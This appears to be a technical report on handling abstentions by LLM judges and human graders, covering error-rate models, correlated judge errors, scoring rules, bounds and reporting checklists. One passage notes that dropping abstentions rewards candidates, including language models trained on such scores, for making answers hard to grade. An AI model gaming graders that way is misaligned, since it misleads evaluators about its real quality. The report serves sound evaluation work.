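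The full model allows different error rates for each true score. To fit it, evaluators usually start with guesses at the true scores, such as the majority verdicts. They estimate each judge's matrix from those guesses, use the matrices to improve the guesses, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. The model would fit the verdicts equally well if the labels "correct" and "wrong" were swapped and every judge were mostly wrong, so evaluators must also assume that the judges generally do better than chance.

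Early proofs that the model is identifiable on scales with several levels used the joint verdicts of three judges at a time. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, showed that pairs can be enough. Joint frequencies for pairs take less data to estimate than those for triples. The condition for pairs to be enough, in its ideal form, is that for every score, some judge gives that score only to answers that deserve it.

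To see why this helps, suppose judge 1 never passes a wrong answer. The answers it passes are all correct, so judge 2's verdicts on them show how judge 2 treats correct answers. If judge 1 also never fails a correct answer, judge 2's verdicts on the answers judge 1 fails show how judge 2 treats wrong ones. Once we know judge 2's matrix, we can use the mixture equation to find the share of correct answers, and then work out judge 1's rates.

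If judge 1 can abstain, it only has to be right when it gives a score, rather than on every answer as under forced choice. But independence becomes harder to defend, because judge 1 probably scores the easier answers. Judge 2 will make fewer mistakes on those than on the rest, so the method will overestimate judge 2's accuracy.

*Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) relaxed the requirements of the main earlier method, which needed two separate groups of judges, each with a near-specialist for every score. Ibrahim and Fu's method needs only one near-specialist per score among all the judges. However, it also requires knowing how often each judge would agree with an independent copy of itself. Nobody can observe this, so the method reconstructs it from the judge's joint verdicts with two others,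 which takes at least three judges.

### What abstention adds when there are two judges

Comparing the number of observed frequencies with the number of unknowns gives a rough idea of what the verdicts can determine. Two pass/fail judges produce four combinations of verdicts under forced choice. The frequencies add up to 1, so three are free. Each judge has two unknown error rates, and the share of correct answers is also unknown, making five unknowns. If both judges may abstain, there are nine combinations and four unknown rates per judge. A second population of answers, such as those of another candidate, adds a new set of frequencies but only one new unknown if constancy holds (all counts worked here):

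| Judges and populations | Forced choice: observed / unknown | With abstention: observed / unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges, one population | 3 / 5 | 8 / 9 |
| Two judges, two populations | 6 / 6 | 16 / 10 |
| Three judges, one population | 7 / 7 | 26 / 13 |

With two judges and one population, the error rates stay undetermined in both formats. Abstention seems to bring the evaluator closer, with one unknown too many instead of two, but this is an illusion. Under the model, the table of joint verdicts is

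$$M=\pi\,\theta_{1}^{\text{correct}}\bigl(\theta_{2}^{\text{correct}}\bigr)^{\top}+(1-\pi)\,\theta_{1}^{\text{wrong}}\bigl(\theta_{2}^{\text{wrong}}\bigr)^{\top},$$

where the θ's are the columns of the two judges' matrices. A 3×3 table built from only two such products always has a determinant of zero. This constraint means that only seven of the eight frequencies can vary freely, so the verdicts still leave two unknowns too many.

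The constraint is useful as a test of the model. Suppose half of a candidate's answers are correct. Two judges each pass 60% of correct answers, fail 80% of wrong ones and abstain on the rest. If they are independent, their joint verdicts are:

| | Judge 2 passes | Judge 2 abstains | Judge 2 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 passes | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Judge 1 abstains | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Judge 1 fails | 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

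These judges never contradict each other. In that case, a zero determinant means that the rate of joint abstention must be

$$\frac{0.12\times0.12}{0.18}+\frac{0.08\times0.08}{0.32}=0.10,$$

as it is here. If the judges instead abstained on exactly the same answers, each judge's own frequencies would be unchanged but the joint abstention rate would be 0.30. The test would expose the dependence. (It is the single-judge line test in another form, with judge 1's three verdicts taking the place of three candidates.)

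With two populations, even forced choice can determine everything. Suppose one judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and another passes 80% and 20%. They grade candidates A and B from the first section, whose true shares of correct answers are 60% and 80%. The joint verdicts are:

| | Both pass | Only judge 1 passes | Only judge 2 passes | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.456 | 0.204 | 0.104 | 0.236 |
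| Candidate B | 0.588 | 0.192 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

Each row forms a 2×2 matrix, *M*ₐ for A and *M*ᵦ for B, with judge 1's verdicts as rows. The eigenvalues of *M*ₐ*M*ᵦ⁻¹ are π_A/π_B and (1 − π_A)/(1 − π_B), and the eigenvectors are judge 1's columns. Here the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 2, so π_A is 60% and π_B is 80%. The eigenvectors, scaled to sum to 1, are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). Swapping the eigenvalues gives the mirror-image solution, in which both judges do worse than chance (worked here).

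The second judge is a large gain, because one judge could only rank these candidates. But with six observed frequencies and six unknowns, there are no spare data to test the assumptions. If a judge favoured B, the equations would usually still have a solution that fits the data exactly, but it would be wrong. With abstention, there are 16 frequencies and 10 unknowns, and the six extra frequencies can reveal that the judges are not independent or that a judge treats the candidates differently.

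Having six equations for six unknowns does not guarantee a usable solution. If A and B have the same share of correct answers, B's table duplicates A's and adds no information. If the shares are merely close, a solution exists, but sampling noise will make the estimates unreliable.

Like the line test, spare frequencies can't expose every shared mistake. In the example where half the answers are correct, if both judges treated a fifth of the wrong answers exactly like correct ones, their joint verdicts would match those for a population in which 60% of the answers really were correct, and the determinant would still be zero. Adding more judges wouldn't help if they made the same mistake on the same answers, because the verdicts would only identify which answers look correct.

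### When judges make the same mistakes

Dependence between judges can also make less accurate judges look more accurate than better ones. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are copies of one model that is right 70% of the time, and judge 3 is independent and right 80% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with judge 3 on 62% of answers. The formula for three judges then gives the copies an accuracy of 100% and judge 3 an accuracy of 62% (calculated for this report).

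Knowing the judges' true accuracies doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the two copies pass an answer, judge 3 fails it, and correct and wrong answers are equally common. Treating the three verdicts as independent gives the answer a 58% chance of being correct, but counting the copies as one judge lowers this to 37%, so the answer is probably wrong (calculated here). In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) give a more extreme example with three judges, in which assuming independence leads to near-certainty in the wrong label. They also prove that the problem can persist with any number of judges. They propose a method that models which judges tend to vote together, and it outperformed the classical methods on three datasets.

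Different model judges are not copies, but their errors overlap heavily. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common as correct. A standard formula converts *n* judges, whose errors have an average correlation ρ, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

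$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority verdict was right on 72% of items, compared with about 94% in a simulation where judges with the same error rates voted independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

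More accurate judges can still make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* examined GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on 91% to 93% of comparisons between two answers. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A larger panel that included weaker models provided as much evidence as 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for these three, but its majority vote was right slightly less often (91.5% against 93.3%). The effective number measures how much independent evidence a panel has, so it's a poor guide to which panel is most accurate.

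The judges in these two studies had to choose a verdict, so it isn't known how much an abstention option would help. There is reason to doubt that it would remove the shared errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on graded scales, language models were most likely to repeat the errors of the classifier Jev when Jev was most confident. They repeated 81% to 93% of those high-confidence errors, depending on the dataset, compared with the 34% to 64% expected from independent judges. If each judge abstained when unsure, these errors would remain among the verdicts that were given.

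### Taking the majority of committed verdicts

The simplest way to pool verdicts is to ignore abstentions and take the majority of the rest, but this gives the judge least willing to abstain more influence over the hardest answers. If four judges abstain on every hard answer and a fifth never abstains, the fifth alone decides those answers, even if it is guessing. Requiring verdicts from a minimum number of judges prevents this but leaves more answers unscored.

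Abstentions also use the grading budget if they cost as much as labels. In the previous section, the leading term of Ding and Zhou's bound on the number of workers is 1/(2μ − 1)² without an "unsure" option and 1/((2*T* − 1)²η) with one. The workers' average accuracy is μ, and η is the share who give a label instead of abstaining, each with an accuracy of at least *T*.

If μ is 0.6 and *T* is 0.8, the option pays only if more than about 11% of workers commit. The last column estimates the number of workers needed for a majority that is right 95% of the time, if those who commit are right exactly 80% of the time and a coin breaks ties (calculated here):

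| Format | Leading term | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| No unsure option | 25 | About 65 |
| Unsure option, 25% commit | 11.1 | About 28 |
| Unsure option, 10% commit | 27.8 | About 70 |

The leading terms leave out constants that differ between the formats. With these constants included, Ding and Zhou's guarantee at 95% reliability requires 170 workers without the option to abstain and 189 with it when 25% commit, so the option no longer appears to help. The direct estimates suggest that this is because the bounds are loose, rather than because the option really requires more workers. The constant doubles again in their version where workers decide for themselves whether to commit.

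That version also assumes that confident workers tend to be skilled, and it screens out workers who fail a short test on questions with known answers. Ding and Zhou tested the scheme only on simulated workers, whose average accuracy was 52%. The savings were larger when the workers' ability varied more, because there were more highly accurate workers to keep.

The analysis treats every question as equally hard. In practice, 25% of judges may give a verdict on average, but only 5% on the hardest answers. An evaluator could start with a few judges and add more only for answers with too few verdicts, but the added judges may also abstain because those answers are hard to judge.

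### Weighting judges by estimated accuracy

If judges differ in accuracy, the better ones should count for more. Under the Dawid–Skene model, the best weight for a verdict is the logarithm of its probability on correct answers divided by its probability on wrong ones. This gives abstentions a weight too. The judge in the first section abstained on 15% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so each abstention halves the odds that the answer is correct. The table applies the model to three independent judges of this kind, when half of all answers are correct (worked here):

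| Verdicts | Majority of committed verdicts | Probability that the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes | Pass | 99% |
| Two passes, one fail | Pass | 72% |
| One pass, two abstentions | Pass | 57% |
| One pass, one fail, one abstention | Tie | 20% |
| Three abstentions | None | 11% |

The majority rule treats one pass and two abstentions like three passes, but under the model the first case is close to undecided. If a judge abstains more often on correct answers, its abstention would instead raise the probability that the answer is correct. The weights therefore have to be estimated from data, which takes many answers.

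The amount of data needed grows quickly on finer scales. A Dawid–Skene judge has 20 free rates on a five-level scale, or 25 if it may abstain. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, uses the order of the grades to describe each judge with five numbers, one for how well its ratings track quality and four for its thresholds between grades. Ahn proves that Dawid–Skene needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy, even when the assumptions of both models hold. On three benchmarks, the method's scores correlated better with human ratings than those of the other pooling methods tested. However, the method assumes that every judge rates every item, and an abstention has no place in the order of grades. Leaving abstentions out of the calculation would be safe only if they carried no information about quality.

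Kohli's results were less encouraging. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items raised the majority's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%, and Dawid–Skene lowered it to 70.7%. Across four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. The findings are compatible with Ahn's, because Ahn proves that weighting helps more when judges differ more in reliability, and Kohli's nine judges had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%.

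Rules designed for shared errors don't reliably beat a plain majority either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared four rules and found that the best one depended on which judges failed together. When the researchers used 100 trusted examples to choose a rule for each of eight factuality datasets, they chose the plain majority every time. A plain majority is a sensible default for judges of similar quality, with a minimum number of committed verdicts if they can abstain. Weighting the judges is worth trying when some are clearly worse, if the evaluator checks the result against trusted grades.

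### Treating joint abstention as a warning

The last row of the weighting table shows where the Dawid–Skene model can be badly wrong, because it treats three abstentions as three separate pieces of evidence against an answer. If all three judges abstained because the same file was missing, their abstentions provide no evidence about the answer's quality. An evaluator should therefore check the item for a fault before using the model to convert joint abstentions into a score.

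The determinant test can estimate how many items are affected. For the two judges who never contradict each other, suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers have a missing file that makes both abstain. From the other verdicts, the evaluator would expect 95 joint abstentions, but finds 145. The excess of 50 is the estimated number of faulty items, with a standard error of about 17 (calculated for this report). Very hard answers could produce the same excess, so someone still has to read the answers on which both judges abstained.

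Grouping abstentions by criterion can show where to start. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, most abstentions fell on the criterion about recovering from errors, where Jev abstained on 17 of the 25 conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna on 11. Both abstained on 10 of the same conversations, compared with the 7 or 8 expected if they had abstained independently (calculated here from the study's counts). Most of the overlap therefore came from the criterion, and comparatively little from particular conversations.

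Evaluators should record joint abstentions separately from split votes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that when judges report probabilities, an average near 0.5 can come from judges who are all unsure or from confident judges who favour opposite answers. Evaluators should also review splits, because in *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, human graders disagreed more often on answers where two model judges also disagreed. But the two model judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, so reviewing only splits and abstentions would miss many mistakes. The review should also include a random sample of answers on which every judge agreed.

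## Scoring and reporting when some verdicts are missing

Even a good panel will leave some answers without a score, and the evaluator still has to publish a result. Suppose a judge passes 560 of a candidate's 1,000 answers, fails 240 and abstains on 200. The pass rate is 70% (560/800) if the evaluator drops the abstentions and 56% if they count as fails. The evaluator can also report abstentions as a separate category, giving 56% passes, 24% fails and 20% abstentions.

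### Three treatments of an abstention

The 70% is the pass rate among answers the judge scored, and the 56% is the share of all answers that it passed. A company that publishes a chatbot's answer only if the judge passes it needs the 56%, because an unscored answer stays unpublished. A teacher comparing two students may need neither, since no student should lose marks for a file the school lost. Keeping all three frequencies avoids choosing between the two percentages too early, but it doesn't always produce a ranking.

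Evaluators often inherit the choice from their software. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch provide four settings for a criterion the judge can't assess, called SKIP, ZERO, PARTIAL and FAIL. The default, SKIP, removes the criterion's points from the maximum as well as from the score. Their demonstration rubric for an essay on the Industrial Revolution gives 30 points for causes, 30 for effects, 12 for structure and 8 for a criterion about Britain, with a 15-point penalty for errors. Suppose an essay earns the points for causes and structure, misses those for Britain and contains no errors, but the judge can't assess its account of the effects (worked here):

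| Treatment of the missing criterion | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Skip it | 42 / 50 | 0.84 |
| Give half credit | 57 / 80 | 0.71 |
| Give no credit | 42 / 80 | 0.53 |

When a criterion deducts points, recording a missing verdict as "not met" helps the candidate. For example, if the judge can't tell whether an essay contains errors, "not met" treats the essay as having none. An evaluator who wants to be strict should therefore assign the verdict that gives the candidate the lower score, which for a penalty is "met".

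### How the treatment changes a judge's measured accuracy

The same choice arises when an evaluator checks a judge against human labels. In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch work through an example with 100 items, in which the judge and the human labeller can both abstain:

| Human label | Judge passes | Judge fails | Judge abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 10 | 5 |
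| Fail | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

They measure accuracy and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The same 100 items give three results:

| Treatment | Items counted | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop items with an abstention | 70 | 0.714 | 0.416 |
| Count abstentions as fails | 100 | 0.700 | 0.394 |
| Keep abstention as a category | 100 | 0.600 | 0.370 |

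Dropping abstentions measures how well the judge and the human agree when both give a score. It ignores the 10 items that the judge scored but the human considered impossible to assess, and the 10 that the judge declined but the human could score. Counting abstentions as fails measures how well the judge separates passes from everything else, so an abstention matched with a fail counts as full agreement. Keeping abstention as a separate category also tests whether the judge abstains on the same items as the human.

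The ordinary three-category kappa treats every mismatch as equally bad. An evaluator could instead give each kind of mismatch its own penalty. If confusing an abstention with a score carries half the penalty of confusing a pass with a fail, kappa barely changes, from 0.370 to 0.368. If confusing an abstention with a fail carries no penalty, kappa becomes 0.394, the same as when abstentions count as fails (calculated here). Choosing how to treat abstentions therefore amounts to choosing these penalties, and Rao and Callison-Burch recommend stating them.

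Rao and Callison-Burch also warn against presenting several correlation coefficients as separate evidence. For pass/fail verdicts, the Pearson, Spearman and tie-corrected Kendall coefficients are always equal. The coefficients generally differ if the evaluator codes abstentions as 0.5, but that value is arbitrary.

With more than two judges, the evaluator also has to decide who counts as a rater. *Measuring agreement among several raters* extends Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for groups of raters, by counting only those who had the opportunity to classify an item. This rule excludes a judge whose software call failed, but it shouldn't exclude a judge that abstained, because that judge had the opportunity to classify the item.

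The three accuracies in the 100-item example are fairly close, but the treatment can completely change which method looks best. Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, compared five ways of classifying 300 growths near the ovaries as benign or malignant, using laboratory examination after surgery as the standard of truth. One was an expert's assessment. Two were established tools, a checklist called the Simple Rules and a statistical model called ADNEX. The others were two ChatGPT prompts, of which only prompt B included a blood test result. The Simple Rules didn't apply to 74 growths, and ChatGPT sometimes gave no definite answer. The last column is calculated here from the study's counts:

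| Method | Growths left unclassified | Accuracy if these count as errors | Accuracy if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| ADNEX | 0 | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| ChatGPT, prompt B | 13 | 74.7% | 78.0% |
| ChatGPT, prompt A | 27 | 73.3% | 80.6% |
| Simple Rules | 74 | 66.7% | 88.5% |

The Simple Rules move from last place to first, and the two ChatGPT prompts swap places. But the last column isn't a fair comparison, because the expert classified all 300 growths and the Simple Rules classified only 226, which may have been the easier ones. Comparing both on those 226 would be fairer.

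What a clinic does with the unclassified cases also affects its accuracy. The Simple Rules could not classify 74 of the 300 growths, and 51 of those 74 were malignant. A clinic that treated all 74 as malignant would have been right about 251 of the 300 growths, or 83.7% (calculated here), whereas counting all 74 as errors assumes that the clinic would get every one of them wrong.

Forensic scientists also disagree about how to score inconclusive verdicts. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) examines one study of fingerprint examiners and one of bullet examiners. The error rates reported in both studies in effect treat inconclusive verdicts as correct. Some researchers would exclude these verdicts instead, and others would treat them as potential errors. If inconclusive verdicts count as correct, the Simple Rules score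 91.3% (calculated here), and an examiner who finds every comparison inconclusive gets a perfect score.

Dropping unclear verdicts can also make judges look more alike than they are. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judge models compare pairs of responses, both overall and on attributes such as clarity and detail, then excluded two judges that were badly swayed by the order of the responses. When two of the remaining 19 preferred different responses overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons on average. This figure includes only comparisons where both judges made a definite choice and kept to it when the responses swapped places, so agreement across all comparisons could well be lower.

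Readers can rarely tell how a paper treated missing verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 papers on judge models. By our count from their table, the main subject was graded scores in 11 papers, comparisons of two answers in seven, pass/fail verdicts in three, panels of judges in two, and labels with several categories in one. Some papers excluded ties, invalid outputs and abstentions, while others merged them into an ordinary verdict. Almost none presented this as a deliberate choice. One paper reported agreement both with and without ties. Another used prompts that mentioned insufficient information but didn't report it as a separate outcome.

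### When the ranking survives

If constancy holds, the ranking of the candidates is more robust than their scores. Let *p*₁ and *p*₀ be the shares of all correct and all wrong answers that the judge passes, and *c*₁ and *c*₀ its coverage of each. A candidate whose share of correct answers is π then has these scores (worked here):

$$S_{\text{fail}}=p_0+\pi(p_1-p_0),\qquad S_{\text{drop}}=\frac{p_0+\pi(p_1-p_0)}{c_0+\pi(c_1-c_0)}.$$

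Counting abstentions as fails means ranking the candidates by pass rate, so, as before, it keeps them in the right order if *p*₁ > *p*₀. For dropping, the slope of the second score has the same sign as

$$p_1c_0-p_0c_1,$$

so the order survives if *p*₁*c*₀ > *p*₀*c*₁. Dividing both sides by *c*₀*c*₁ gives *p*₁/*c*₁ > *p*₀/*c*₀, which means that, among the answers it scores, the judge passes correct ones more often than wrong ones.

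Either condition can fail while the other holds. The table gives one judge of each kind and two candidates with true shares of 0.7 and 0.5 (worked here):

| Judge | Dropping: better candidate, worse candidate | Counting as fails: better candidate, worse candidate |
|---|---|---|
| *p*₁ = 0.50, *c*₁ = 0.95, *p*₀ = 0.40, *c*₀ = 0.45 | 0.588, 0.643 (reversed) | 0.470, 0.450 |
| *p*₁ = 0.40, *c*₁ = 0.45, *p*₀ = 0.45, *c*₀ = 0.95 | 0.692, 0.607 | 0.415, 0.425 (reversed) |

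The judge in the first row abstains on 55% of wrong answers and passes nearly all the others, so dropping its abstentions hides most of the worse candidate's mistakes. The judge in the second row abstains on 55% of correct answers, perhaps because it has trouble verifying them. Counting those abstentions as fails lowers the better candidate's score more than the worse one's.

Both judges are peculiar, since the first fails correct answers more often than wrong ones and the second passes wrong answers more often than correct ones. If *f*₁ and *f*₀ are the fail rates for correct and wrong answers, then *c* = *p* + *f*, and the condition for dropping becomes *p*₁*f*₀ > *p*₀*f*₁. A judge therefore meets both conditions if it passes correct answers more often than wrong ones and fails wrong answers more often than correct ones. Under constancy, the better candidate always has more passes and fewer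 fails with such a judge, so giving an abstention any fixed credit between 0 and 1 also preserves the order.

This provides a check that takes no extra work. If one candidate has both more passes and more fails than another, and the differences are too large to be noise, either the judge isn't that good or constancy has failed.

### When the judge abstains more on one candidate

Even a judge that never gives a wrong score can rank candidates incorrectly if it abstains more on one of them. Take two new candidates, A and B, that answer the same questions, half easy and half hard. A is right on 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, and B on 85% and 35%. The judge scores everything correctly except that it abstains on 80% of B's hard answers, whether or not they are right (worked here):

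| | True share correct | Pass | Fail | Abstain | Score if dropped | Score if counted as fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.767 | 0.46 |

Dropping the abstentions puts B ahead because most of B's remaining answers are easy. The free check detects the problem, since A has more passes and more fails than B.

Counting abstentions as fails puts A and B in the right order here, but it widens the gap between them from 10 points to 24. If the judge had abstained on 80% of A's hard answers instead, A would have scored 50% and B 60%, which is the wrong order.

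Another option is to compare the candidates only on questions where the judge scored both answers. If the questions that remain are typical of their halves, A gets 83% and B 77%, so the order is right, but both scores are for an easier test. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch do the same with judges, comparing each pair on the items that both scored. They warn that different tables cover different sets of items, because abstentions and failed calls drop out.

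Dropping abstentions also gives candidates a reason to be hard to grade. Making an answer impossible to grade raises a candidate's expected score whenever that answer is less likely to pass than the candidate's other answers are on average. If B could do this with all its hard answers, its score would rise from 60% to 85%. A student could do it with bad handwriting, and a language model with long, confusing arguments.

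Under *Autorubric*'s default setting, an answer with nothing left to score gets 0, but an essay that earned the 30 points for causes and could not be assessed on any other criterion would get 30/30. The framework's scores can serve as rewards for training language models. Training on them could unintentionally favour unreadable answers, though this is an inference from the arithmetic, not an observed result.

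Counting abstentions as fails removes the incentive for candidates to provoke them, but it also punishes candidates for problems they didn't cause. If the judge gives a reason for each abstention, the evaluator can tell whether the candidate caused it. A candidate who omits required work or writes illegibly can lose the points, but one whose file the evaluator lost should not. Other answers, such as an original proof, are hard to judge for good reasons, and the evaluator needs a way to estimate their scores.

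### What dropping assumes

Dropping abstentions is safe only if the unscored answers resemble the scored ones. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) explains the terms that statisticians use for missing data, which apply to judges as follows:

- **Missing completely at random:** The abstention has nothing to do with the answer, as when a server fault deletes random files. Dropping then loses precision but doesn't bias the score.
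- **Missing at random:** The abstention depends only on things the evaluator has recorded. B's abstentions are an example if the evaluator has recorded which questions are hard, because within the hard half the judge abstains regardless of quality.
- **Not missing at random:** The abstention depends on the missing score itself, even after allowing for everything on record. A judge that hesitates to fail fluent but wrong answers abstains in this way.

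Although B's missing verdicts are called "missing at random", dropping them still gives a misleading score. The evaluator can correct for this. The judge scored one in five of B's hard answers, so the evaluator counts each scored hard answer five times. B's score becomes 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.60, which is correct.

The correction fails if the fifth of the hard answers that the judge scores is unrepresentative. Suppose the judge can follow only B's short proofs, which are right 70% of the time, and nobody has recorded proof length, so the weighting can't adjust for it. The same weighting gives B 77.5%, although its true share of correct answers is still 60% (our calculation).

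*Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* cites earlier work suggesting that human test-takers tend to skip questions they expect to get wrong, so ignoring the skipped questions makes their error rate look too low. The paper also found evidence that responses were not missing at random in a study of palm-print examiners, who left 27.5% of items unanswered. The paper treats inconclusive verdicts as answers, so its evidence concerns skipped items rather than abstentions.

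Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, reviewed 110 articles on medical tests and stress that nobody can deduce the cause of missing results from the data itself. They recommend checking whether recorded variables predict which results are missing. For a judge, these could include the candidate, the topic, the criterion and the answer's length. A strong pattern rules out the assumption that verdicts are missing completely at random, but finding no pattern doesn't prove it.

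Some researchers ignore missing data when it makes up less than 5% or 10% of the total. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* notes that this rule is meant for data missing for reasons unrelated to its value, and that data missing for other reasons can cause bias even when there is little of it. A 5% abstention rate could easily matter if two candidates are three points apart.

Medical researchers disagree about whether to count indeterminate results as errors. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends doing so instead of excluding them, so that a study doesn't overstate a test's accuracy. Stahlmann and colleagues cite work showing that counting them as errors also gives substantially biased estimates. The two views are compatible if the evaluator treats the resulting accuracy as a lower limit instead of an estimate.

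### Worst-case bounds

In the opening example, 70% of the scored answers pass and coverage is 80%, so passes make up 56% of all the answers. The overall pass rate could be as low as that, if every unscored answer deserves a fail, or as high as 76%, if every one deserves a pass.

For any scale from *L* to *H*, a mean score *m* at coverage *c* implies an overall mean between

$$cm+(1-c)L\quad\text{and}\quad cm+(1-c)H.$$

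If the mean score is 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, again at 80% coverage, the overall mean therefore lies between 3.24 and 4.04 (our calculation). For a pass rate, the distance between the bounds equals the share of missing scores, however many answers the evaluator collects. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces this approach to Manski (1989). The paper argues that starting without assumptions gives the most credible conclusions, and that assuming the data are missing at random gives a single number but may make the conclusions much less credible.

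The bounds cover only the missing scores. They take the judge's committed verdicts as correct, and they don't include sampling noise.

Such bounds are often too wide to rank candidates. A's score is exactly 70%, while B's could be anywhere from 46% to 86%. B's score is 0.46 + 0.40*x*, where *x* is the share of its unscored answers that are correct, so B beats A only if *x* is more than 60%. All of the unscored answers are to hard questions, and B got only 35% of its scored hard answers right. B would have to do much better on the answers the judge declined to score than on the hard ones it scored, which gives the evaluator a reason to doubt that B is better.

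A second judge can narrow the bounds if it is willing to score the answers that the first one declined. Suppose it passes 90% of the answers that the first judge passes, 20% of those it fails and 48% of those it declines. If the second judge treats good and bad answers the same way whether or not the first judge abstained, the share *x* of declined answers that deserve a pass satisfies

$$0.90x+0.20(1-x)=0.48,$$

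so *x* is 0.4. The overall pass rate is then 0.56 + 0.20 × 0.4 = 64%. But the declined answers are probably harder for the second judge too. If it passes 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, the same 48% implies that only a fifth deserve a pass, and the overall rate is 60% (worked here).

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) develops a more general version that can use inaccurate measurements from language models. In a partly simulated customer-service experiment, even simple measurements made the bounds about 89% narrower on average. Such methods generally require the extra measurement to be unrelated to whether the score is missing among answers with the same score. This condition is hard to meet when both judges are language models, because they are likely to struggle with the same answers.

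### Having people grade a sample of the abstentions

The most direct remedy is to find out what some of the unscored answers deserve. In the opening example, the evaluator could pick 50 of the 200 at random and give them to qualified people. If 20 of the 50 pass, about 40% of the unscored answers deserve a pass, and the overall rate is

$$0.80\times0.70+0.20\times0.40=0.64.$$

The small sample of abstentions leaves an uncertainty of less than three points either way at 95% confidence, whereas the bounds were 20 points apart. Grading 50 answers drawn from the whole set, without using the judge, would leave about 13 points either way. The sample of abstentions is more precise because its error affects only a fifth of the total (all figures calculated here). Like the bounds, this estimate assumes that the judge's committed verdicts are right. Checking some of those verdicts requires separate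 trusted grades.

The sample has to be random, because graders who choose the answers that look quickest to grade will reproduce the judge's bias toward easy cases. The graders should also have whatever the judge lacked, such as a missing file, a reference answer or more specialised knowledge.

Human graders may abstain too. If they pass 20 of the 50, fail 25 and can't settle 5, the pass rate for the sample is between 40% and 50%, and the overall rate is between 64% and 66%. The overall rate is again a range, but now only two points wide.

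When comparing candidates, the evaluator should sample each one's abstentions separately, because the unscored answers may differ in quality. B has many more abstentions than A, so most of the human grading should go to B's unscored answers. If people grade 100 of them and pass 35, B's estimated pass rate becomes 0.46 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 60%, give or take about four points. By this report's calculation, that puts A ahead, even though B scored higher when the evaluator dropped the abstentions.

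### What to report

Readers need both the final score and the number of verdicts it is based on. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee et al.) reports abstention rates beside its reliability scores, and these rates show that two judges' scores on one group of tests were based on only about half of the altered items.

Publishing a checklist doesn't guarantee that researchers will follow it. Under STARD, a medical reporting checklist, authors should explain how they handled indeterminate results. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 radiology articles from 2015 and 2019 and found that fewer than 20% included this explanation. Journals and benchmark organisers may need to require it.

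For the opening example, most of it fits in a few lines (wording proposed here):

> The judge passed 560 answers, failed 240 and abstained on 200 (coverage 80%). The pass rate was 70% among scored answers and between 56% and 76% among all answers, depending on how many of the abstentions should have passed. People graded 50 randomly chosen abstentions and passed 20, which gives an estimated overall pass rate of 64%.

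The following checklist draws partly on Rao and Callison-Burch's longer one:

- **Instructions:** Give the scale, the permitted reasons for abstaining and any confidence threshold.
- **Counts:** For each candidate, list every score, abstentions, criteria that didn't apply and failed outputs separately. If the judge compares answers, list ties too.
- **Treatment:** Say how each headline number handles abstentions, and whether another treatment would change the ranking.
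- **Level:** Say whether an abstention on one criterion leaves the whole answer unscored.
- **Comparisons:** Say whether the candidates' scores come from the same questions.
- **Bounds:** Give the lowest and highest scores that the missing verdicts allow.
- **Follow-up:** Say how many abstentions people graded, how the evaluator chose them and what the graders found.
- **Accuracy of the judge:** Publish the full table of verdicts against human labels, including abstentions on both sides. Give selective accuracy and coverage together, and state the costs behind any weighted kappa.
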